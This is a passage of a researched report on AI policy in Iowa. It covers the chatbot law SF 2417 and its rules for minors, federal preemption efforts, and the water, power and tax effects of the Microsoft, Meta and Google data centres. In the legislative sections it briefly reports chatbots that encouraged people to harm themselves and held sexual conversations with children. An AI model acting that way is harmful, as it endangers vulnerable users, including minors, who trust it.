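Minors get further protection. The operator must always tell them that they are talking to AI, even when it is obvious. It must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexual images for them, encouraging them to have sex or sexually objectifying them. The operator may not give them points or similar rewards at unpredictable intervals to keep them engaged. It must also offer privacy settings to minors and to the parents of children under 13. What it must offer parents of teenagers depends on the risks.

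One rule in the section on minors may also apply to adults, because it does not specify "minor account holder" as most of the section's other rules do. It requires reasonable measures against statements that would make "a reasonable individual" think the chatbot is human, including claims of sentience and simulated romance. If the rule covers adults, companies that sell AI romantic partners could have to redesign them. The attorney general must write rules to administer the law and could address the question in them. Nate Willems will probably write those rules, since Brenna Bird conceded the attorney general's race to him in November 2026.

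Only the attorney general can enforce SF 2417. A court can order an operator to stop, and the operator owes the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The penalty is capped at $500,000 per operator, or 500 violations at $1,000 each. The law does not define what counts as one violation. If every conversation counts, a popular service could reach the cap in a day, and the court order would then matter far more than the penalty.

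Representative Austin Harris, a Republican who argued for the bill in the House, said chatbots had encouraged people seeking mental health advice to harm themselves. He called the bill "at least" a start, according to GovTech's *Iowa Bill Restricting AI Chatbots Heads to Governor’s Desk*, and Wichtendahl also voted for it but hoped for more. The law addresses Harris's concern only indirectly, by requiring a protocol and a referral, and does not expressly forbid a chatbot from encouraging self-harm.

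Ritland argued for a stronger law in *Iowa’s new AI law is a start, but stronger regulations are needed* (2026). The law does not require companies to verify ages, obtain parental consent, report serious incidents, undergo audits or stop selling the health information that users reveal, and individuals cannot sue. The missing age check is the most serious gap, because the law counts someone as a minor only if the operator knows, or is reasonably certain, that the person is under 18. A 14-year-old who claims to be 20 may lose the extra protection, and a company that learns little about its users has fewer duties.

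A rival House bill, HSB 647, had some of what Ritland wanted. It would have required age verification, and peer-reviewed evidence of safety for chatbots that gave children mental health support. Parents could have sued for $100 to $750, or for actual damages if higher, according to BillTrack50 (2026). Sorensen argued that "kids are trusting bots over parents, teachers and counselors", but planned to narrow the bill because of a new executive order from President Trump, according to Iowa Public Radio's *Lawmakers look to restrict AI chatbots to protect underage users* (2026). The legislature instead passed the Senate's bill, SF 2417, which had lighter requirements. That bill began as a separate draft, so the lighter requirements do not prove that the order weakened it.

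### The federal moratorium of 2025

Trump's order followed a failed attempt in Congress. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decision systems, according to the New York Law Journal. The Senate changed the moratorium into a condition on broadband funding, according to MultiState's *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*.

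Supporters wanted to spare developers from following fifty sets of rules. A letter to readers from the education company DeepLearning.AI, *How The U.S. “One Big Beautiful Bill” Will Shape AI Regulation*, warned that "a shifting patchwork of laws" would hamper innovation and bring smaller benefits. Others stressed competition with China. One defender told The Daily Signal that the provision would leave alone states' general laws on privacy, child safety and child sexual abuse material. Tennessee's attorney general disputed that, citing the provision's broad definitions.

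On 27 June 2025 Reynolds and 16 other Republican governors asked congressional leaders to remove the provision. They supported the rest of the budget bill and Trump's aim of American dominance in AI, but objected to suspending state protections for a decade when Congress had written nothing to replace them.

State legislators had already objected to preemption. MacKenzie reported in *State Lawmakers Urge Congress to Drop AI Law Preemption* that 260 of them, from all 50 states and almost evenly split between the parties, signed a letter that June.

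Bird did not join the 40 attorneys general who opposed the federal moratorium in May. Her absence is weak evidence that she supported it, because she later pressed AI companies herself. In August, she and other attorneys general wrote to Meta, OpenAI and others about chatbots that had sexual conversations with children (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Demands Companies End Predatory AI Interactions with Kids*, 2025). In December, she joined a second letter demanding chatbot safeguards (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Continues Fight to Protect Children*, 2025).

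The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the federal moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now*, so both of Iowa's senators, Chuck Grassley and Joni Ernst, voted to remove it. Their votes do not show that either opposed preemption in principle, because a compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years had just collapsed, and even Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main advocate, voted to remove it.

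Iowa's deepfake laws would have survived the House version, which exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties. The state's AI policy probably would have too, since it governs how state employees work rather than what companies may sell. SF 2417 did not exist yet, but the ban would have blocked most or all of it, because it imposes civil penalties and applies only to AI. HSB 294's discrimination rules would have been unenforceable for the same reasons. Its election notice requirement might have survived, since the bill made ignoring it a crime.

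### The executive order of December 2025

In November 2025 House Republican leaders considered attaching preemption to the annual defence bill, according to the Center for American Progress. That attempt also failed, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money.

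The order also told White House officials to draft a law for Congress that would override state AI laws. The draft was to leave some subjects to the states, including child safety, most rules on data centre infrastructure, and state governments' purchase and use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the proposed legislation, so they do not stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from putting one on its list.

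The order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so all of Iowa's AI laws still stand. If Congress enacted a law with the same exceptions, the state's AI policy and SF 2417's protections for minors would probably be safe. SF 2417's duties toward adults would be more at risk, as would most of HSB 294 if a future legislature passed it. The deepfake laws would be an unlikely target because they are not aimed at AI developers.

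The threat to funding made Sorensen reconsider a bill. Six months after the order, however, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

### The federal bills of 2026

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported an AI safety group's objection that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

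Within two weeks, 203 legislators from 42 states had signed a letter against the override, according to *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (Office of State Senator Michael Moore, 2026). Kevin Alons, a Republican state senator from Iowa, was among them.

The draft is narrower than the federal moratorium because it targets how companies develop AI rather than everything states might do about its use. The deepfake laws and the state's AI policy would survive. Most of SF 2417 should too, because notices, crisis referrals and parental controls concern a finished service. A company could still argue that it cannot stop a chatbot from simulating romance without retraining the underlying model, and that the rule requiring this therefore regulates development. Under HSB 294, the lender's duties would probably stand, but the software company's duty to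 document its training data would be at risk.

Another federal bill resembles Iowa's law. In July Representative Mariannette Miller-Meeks, an Iowa Republican, introduced the Conversational AI Services Act, which would require crisis referrals and ban chatbots from simulating romance or claiming sentience, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Iowa House Republican Introduces Bill to Protect Kids from Chatbots* (2026). A federal law like this could coexist with SF 2417 or replace it, depending mainly on whether Congress included a preemption clause.

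*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by September members of Congress were more willing to regulate AI development, but that quick action looked unlikely. Bills the current Congress has not passed will expire when its term ends on 3 January 2027, six months before SF 2417 applies.

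## The Microsoft, Meta and Google data centres

Microsoft, Meta and Google have each been building data centres in Iowa for more than a decade. The state's AI laws and the federal attempts to override them have little effect on these data centres.

### Microsoft in West Des Moines

Around 2008 a consultant looking for land for Microsoft approached West Des Moines, a suburb that now has about 73,000 people. "We took a gamble," Jeff Pomeranz, the city manager at the time, told Business Record (*Growth of data centers in Iowa*). Microsoft opened its first site there in 2012. By spring 2025 it had five campuses and had invested $5 billion to $6 billion, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *An Iowa City With Five Microsoft Data Center Complexes* (2025). In February 2026 the Greater Des Moines Partnership (2026), a business group, counted seven, including two that Microsoft had not yet developed.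 Microsoft expects to finish one of the first five in mid-2028, according to its *Ginger East datacenter construction update*.

The operating sites employ about 540 people, according to Microsoft (2025), and construction of the new ones will need more than 1,660 workers at its peak.

OpenAI trained GPT-4 at one of these sites. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and agreed to supply the computing power for its models. According to Microsoft's *How a small city in Iowa became an epicenter for advancing AI*, the buildings in Iowa already existed, so the two companies could start designing a machine to put in them. In 2020 Microsoft announced a supercomputer for OpenAI with more than 285,000 conventional processor cores and 10,000 graphics processors, but would not tell the Associated Press where it was. Companies often train a large model at a single location because the processors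 have to exchange so much data.

OpenAI says it finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. Few Iowans knew of their state's part in it until late May 2023, when Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said in a speech that GPT-4 "was literally made next to cornfields west of Des Moines". O'Brien and Fingerhut (2023) reported this that September in *A.I. tools fueled a 34% spike in Microsoft's water consumption*. Steve Gaer, who was mayor when Microsoft arrived, praised the "staggering" sum it had paid in taxes but also called the company "pretty secretive".

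### What the Microsoft sites do to the water supply

In July 2022, the month before GPT-4 was completed, Microsoft's West Des Moines sites used about 11.5 million gallons of water from the local utility, West Des Moines Water Works. According to O'Brien and Fingerhut, that was about 6 percent of the district's water use.

Microsoft used about 371,000 gallons of water a day. The utility has 26,000 accounts, according to KCUR's *From water to policing, Midwest cities take on AI with few guardrails* (2025). On a day in June 2025 when lawn watering was banned, the city used about 7.8 million gallons, or 300 per account. At that rate, Microsoft used as much water as about 1,240 average accounts. Businesses raise the average, so Microsoft's use would equal that of an even larger number of ordinary households.

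The 6 percent figure is not typical of the rest of the year. Microsoft cools these buildings with outside air most of the time and uses water only when the temperature is above about 85 °F (29 °C), which happens less than 15 percent of the year. In May 2025 the sites used 2.1 million gallons, according to Techstrong.it's *Microsoft moves ahead with zero water data centers in West Des Moines*. In all of 2024 they used 68.5 million gallons, or 2.62 percent of the system's total, although Microsoft had expanded from three campuses to five since 2022.

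The two percentages may not be strictly comparable. If 11.5 million gallons was 6 percent of the district's water use in July 2022, the district used about 6.2 million gallons a day that month. That is less than its 2024 average of about 7.1 million, which is odd for a hot month.

The 11.5 million gallons figure covers the whole cluster, which ran Microsoft's ordinary cloud services as well as GPT-4's training. It also counts all water withdrawn, including water that went to the wastewater plant after two to five passes through the cooling system. But it covers a single month, which was probably only part of the training, and it leaves out water that evaporated at the power stations supplying the electricity.

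More recent figures are similar. Microsoft used 48.8 million gallons in the first nine months of 2025, according to Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa*, and its share of the utility's monthly pumping ranges from 2 to 7 percent. Microsoft has been one of the city's three largest water users for five years, according to Axios' *The three largest water users in West Des Moines* (2026).

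Lawns use far more water than Microsoft's data centres. In June 2025 high nitrate levels in the rivers limited how much drinking water the region could treat, and the regional utility banned lawn watering for the first time. Daily use in West Des Moines fell by 4.8 million gallons in four days, about thirteen times what Microsoft had used per day in July 2022. Christina Murphy, the general manager of West Des Moines Water Works, said the region would have had the same problem without data centres, according to Axios' *Data centers are not to blame for central Iowa water crisis* (2025).

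The numbers support Murphy's claim, but Microsoft's agreement with the utility lets it take up to 5 million gallons a day, nearly two-thirds of the whole city's daily use during the ban. Microsoft's average use has been far lower, but the utility has to plan for the peak.

Peak use also led to conditions on new sites. In 2022 the utility and the city agreed to consider further Microsoft projects only if the company could "significantly reduce peak water usage". The utility signed an agreement with Microsoft the next year. In August 2024 Microsoft adopted a closed-loop design, which it calls "zero-water", for all new data centres. The city approved a sixth campus that year.

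Microsoft officials told Axios in January 2026 that two more buildings at existing campuses will use the new design (reposted by The Water Network as *Microsoft's next data center buildings to use "zero-water" technology*). The older buildings are still cooled by evaporation, so the change will slow the growth in the sites' water use but not reduce their current use.

Microsoft has also put about $25 million into the local water system. The money went towards a 2-million-gallon tank, which also serves residents, and a well for storing water underground until summer. The company advertises both in *Building Community-First Infrastructure* (2026).

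### Meta in Altoona

Meta, then called Facebook, began developing its campus in Altoona, an eastern suburb of Des Moines, in 2013 and opened it the following year. It has since invested more than $3 billion, and the Greater Des Moines Partnership gives the campus's size as over 5 million square feet. Business Record reported 400 employees.

The site used 1,585,392 megawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, according to Meta's *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025). That was 28 percent more than in 2023. It is an average of about 180 megawatts, roughly what 145,000 American homes use.

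Before Meta came to Altoona, the area north of the interstate had little development because it had no sewer or water lines. Meta paid for a sewer main, better water mains and a water tower, and developers have since built 3.3 million square feet of warehouses nearby. Altoona also decided to increase its own water production, according to Axios' *Norwalk courts a data center dubbed "Project West"* (2025).

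Meta has since featured Altoona in a $6 million advertising campaign. The advocacy group Green America objects in *META's RUSH TO AI* that the advertisements portray Altoona as a struggling farm town, when it is a suburb of the state capital.

### Google in Council Bluffs

Google started first, in 2007, and opened its site in Council Bluffs, on the Missouri River, in 2009. It began a second, much larger campus there in 2016. Business Record lists the two campuses at 5.8 million square feet, with a combined investment of $6.5 billion and about 900 workers. Google had built on only about half the land at the second campus and was planning another data centre in Cedar Rapids at an estimated cost of $576 million.

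Google's Council Bluffs data centre withdrew 1.1 billion gallons of water in 2021, the most of any Google data centre in the United States, according to Trellis' *Sip or guzzle*. That is about 3 million gallons a day, and sixteen times what Microsoft's five West Des Moines campuses used in all of 2024. Google's executives attributed the volume to the size of the site.

Where a data centre gets its water matters as much as how much it uses. Keith Schilling, the state geologist, called the Missouri floodplain "a pretty good place to use a lot of water", because the river helps refill the groundwater in the 100 feet or more of sand and gravel beneath the floodplain. Data centres around Des Moines don't have that groundwater supply. Google aims to replenish 120 percent of the water it uses and says it is about 66 percent of the way to that goal, but it counts projects around the world, which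 may not help replenish an aquifer in Iowa.

### Who pays for the power

MidAmerican Energy, the utility that serves all three sites, must have enough capacity to meet its customers' demand. That demand grew by 2.8 percent in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024, and the company expected a bigger rise in 2025, largely because of data centres. The Iowa Utilities Commission approved the company's proposal for 800 megawatts of solar power but, as of late 2025, had not ruled on its proposal for a 518-megawatt gas plant.

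A regulated utility recovers the cost of a new plant, plus a profit, from its customers over decades, through rates that the commission approves. If a data centre pays for all the capacity it needs, other customers lose nothing and may gain, because the data centre also helps pay for shared power lines. If it pays too little, or closes after ten years when the plant will take another twenty to pay off, households and other businesses have to cover the difference.

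In *Greater Des Moines*, Microsoft promises to pay enough to keep its data centres from raising local electricity prices. Both candidates for governor in 2026 wanted data centre companies to pay all of their costs. Debi Durham, who directs the state's economic development agency, thinks that is unrealistic for new nuclear plants. In December 2026, Durham argued that states would have to invest too (Koons, 2026, *State economic development head*).

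HF 2757, an Iowa law that took effect in July 2026, created sales-tax exemptions and refunds for nuclear plants, according to the Iowa Department of Revenue (2026).

Iowa's only nuclear plant, Duane Arnold, near Cedar Rapids, closed in 2020. According to S&P Global (2026), Google signed a 25-year agreement in October 2025 with the plant's owner, NextEra Energy, to buy power from the 615-megawatt plant once it reopens, which NextEra plans for 2029. Google will take more than 90 percent of the output, according to the Times Republican's *Data center policy a 'ubiquitous' and 'pressing' issue for state lawmakers* (2026). At full power the plant would produce over three times the average power Meta's Altoona campus used in 2024.

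A guaranteed buyer makes the restart much easier to finance. MidAmerican's customers do not have to pay for it through their bills, but they will not get much of the electricity. Google has also proposed a data centre beside the plant, in Palo, and agreed to pay for a regional water study that Linn County will lead, according to *Google gives Palo details and water study on data center* (Billingham, 2026).

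### Taxes

Iowa exempts qualifying data centres from sales tax on servers and other equipment, electricity, and backup generator fuel. The state rate is 6 percent, so a company that buys $1 billion of exempt servers saves $60 million, and it saves again each time it replaces them.

A 2025 law, HF 976, put a time limit on the exemption, but only for data centres that begin operating in 2026 or later, according to Ryan's *Iowa Modifies Data Center Exemption* (2025). The law also requires data centres to register and to report their electricity and backup fuel purchases each year, according to BrownWinick's *Iowa Sales Tax Changes for Data Centers*. The reports go to the tax department, so filing them does not by itself make a site's power use public.

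Rob Sand, now the governor-elect, told a town hall in July 2026 that the state gives "hundreds of millions of dollars" to data centres, according to the Times Republican's *Sand weighs in on data center regulations during town hall at MCC* (2026). That is plausible as a total over many years. Business Record counted nearly $14.7 billion in past and planned investment, and 6 percent of that is about $880 million. This calculation includes some spending on land and buildings, which is not exempt as equipment is, but leaves out electricity.

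The state has also helped individual projects. In 2013 it offered Microsoft up to $20 million in tax benefits for an expansion that would create 29 permanent jobs, according to Area Development's *Microsoft Plans $677.6 Million Expansion To Its West Des Moines* (2013). That is at most about $690,000 per job.

West Des Moines has benefited from local property taxes by using tax increment financing. The city draws a boundary around a site and records the value of the property inside. When data centres raise that value, most of the tax on the increase goes into a fund for public works in the district instead of the general budgets of the city, county and schools. Microsoft gets no property-tax abatement for its Osmium campus, according to the City of West Des Moines' *Microsoft to build $1.5 billion* announcement. The city spends the tax Microsoft pays on the roads, sewers and water lines the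 data centres need.

Microsoft paid $21 million in property taxes in the 2024–25 fiscal year, according to the West Des Moines Chamber's *Microsoft Data Centers*. West Des Moines has built more than $200 million of infrastructure, mostly with money from the data centres, and opened about 4,500 acres to other development. But over 10 percent of its tax base now depends on one company. Ryan Moffatt, the city's development director, acknowledges that the city would suffer if the sites shut down.

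West Des Moines collects Microsoft's property tax, while the whole state forgoes the sales tax. An Iowan who lives far from any data centre therefore bears part of the cost and may see little in return.

### The local building freezes of 2026

By December 2026, dozens of Iowa communities had temporarily banned new data centres to give officials time to write rules. Woodbury County, in the north-west, adopted a one-year moratorium in June. Brummer (2026) reports in *Woodbury County approves 1-year moratorium on data centers* that the small town of Salix had just annexed farmland for a possible data centre and that MidAmerican was offering the site to developers.

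A county's zoning powers stop at the city limits, so the county's freeze probably does not cover the land that prompted it. Residents asked the Salix city council for a separate freeze, but the council rejected it in August. *Northwest Iowa town votes against a data center moratorium* (Brummer, 2026) reports that Google was considering a project near the town.

Secrecy makes these disputes worse. Developers often ask local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements before negotiations begin, partly to keep landowners from raising their prices and competitors from learning of the plans. By the time residents find out which company is involved, it may already have a site and the council's support. Norwalk, a suburb of Des Moines, sought a data centre under the code name "Project West", and the buyer of 300 acres there was still anonymous when Business Record described the sale. The Hubbell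 Environmental Law Initiative reports that Iowans have complained about a lack of verifiable information from developers and too few chances to take part in decisions.

Legislators proposed several state rules in 2026:

- HF 2001 would have required water-efficient cooling, with civil penalties. The House referred it to the Commerce Committee on 13 January, the last action in LegiScan's *Legislative Research*.
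- HF 2447, later renumbered HF 2690, would have required data centres to report their water use to the state and set requirements for their electricity rates. BillTrack50's *IA HF2447* (2026) lists it as dead on 3 May.
- The Iowa Legislature's *House File 2688* would make a company that claims the sales-tax exemption invest at least 5 percent of what it saves. A company that did not would lose its exemption and have to repay that year's savings, according to LegiPlex's *Iowa House Bill HSB727* (2026). A House committee approved the bill on 23 February, according to FastDemocracy's *HSB 727* (2026).

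Federal preemption is not the main obstacle to such rules. Even Trump's executive order proposed leaving most regulation of data centre infrastructure to the states.

### The arguments for growth, limits and ending the tax breaks

Durham accepts that communities need local control and a "framework" for data centres, but opposes any freeze. She argues that America needs AI to compete, AI needs data centres, and a state that refuses them will lose the investment to another state. She sees opposition to new gas plants as part of the same "anti-growth" attitude. Data centres also broaden an economy that relies heavily on farming and, around Des Moines, on finance and insurance.

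Representative Hans Wilz, a Republican from Ottumwa, argues for data centres in rural areas. He said a hyperscale data centre on a suitable site is "like building 1,000 homes as far as the taxation and the energy use". The comparison is reasonable for taxes. A thousand homes worth $300,000 each would add $300 million in property value, and assessors value one of Microsoft's campuses at $755 million. A data centre also adds no pupils to local schools. But the comparison badly understates energy use, since Meta's Altoona campus uses as much electricity as 145,000 homes.

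People who live beside the sites have more immediate complaints. David Roach, whose family has farmed near West Des Moines for over a century, says the lights are "polluting my dark". Margaret VanGinkel, who lives across the road from another Microsoft campus, has had nine years of construction traffic. The disruption that a company calls temporary can last eight to ten years, the time it takes to build a campus.

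Some supporters of a freeze want it to be temporary, and campaign signs in Salix called for a year to study the effects and update the zoning rules. The Iowa chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, wants the state to examine water permits more carefully. Anyone who withdraws more than 25,000 gallons a day needs a permit, and Wally Taylor, the chapter's legal chair, says officials hand them out "like candy" without knowing the condition of the aquifers.

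In *Data centers need to be regulated*, Lear (2026), a retired teacher, proposes treating data centres as Iowa treats casinos, with a local vote and a share of revenue for the community. Lear also wants companies to guarantee the number of permanent jobs, and cites a poll in which 60 percent of Iowans expected data centres to harm the environment.

Sand would allow data centres but wants them to pay "full freight", keep a minimum distance from homes and disclose their water and power use, with expensive penalties for violations. His plan would also require public hearings and make data centres disclose how many permanent jobs they create and the average pay, according to 1430 KASI's *Iowa Governor Candidates Propose State Data Center Regulation* (2026). Zach Lahn, his Republican opponent, also wanted to end the tax breaks and called for a statewide freeze until the rules were ready.

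KIWA Radio's *Governor-elect Sand on budget priorities* lists ending the sales-tax exemption among Sand's campaign proposals. The plan is based on the view that some of the world's richest companies do not need the help. Moffatt's experience gives this view some support, because West Des Moines found that it could attract Microsoft with roads and sewers rather than direct subsidies. But Microsoft was also getting state tax benefits, and it might not have come without them.

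BrownWinick, an Iowa law firm, points out that many more places offer similar exemptions now than when Iowa introduced its own. Repeal would probably not make the companies abandon their existing campuses, where they have already spent billions of dollars. It could affect where they build the next one, and whether they keep installing new servers at the old ones.
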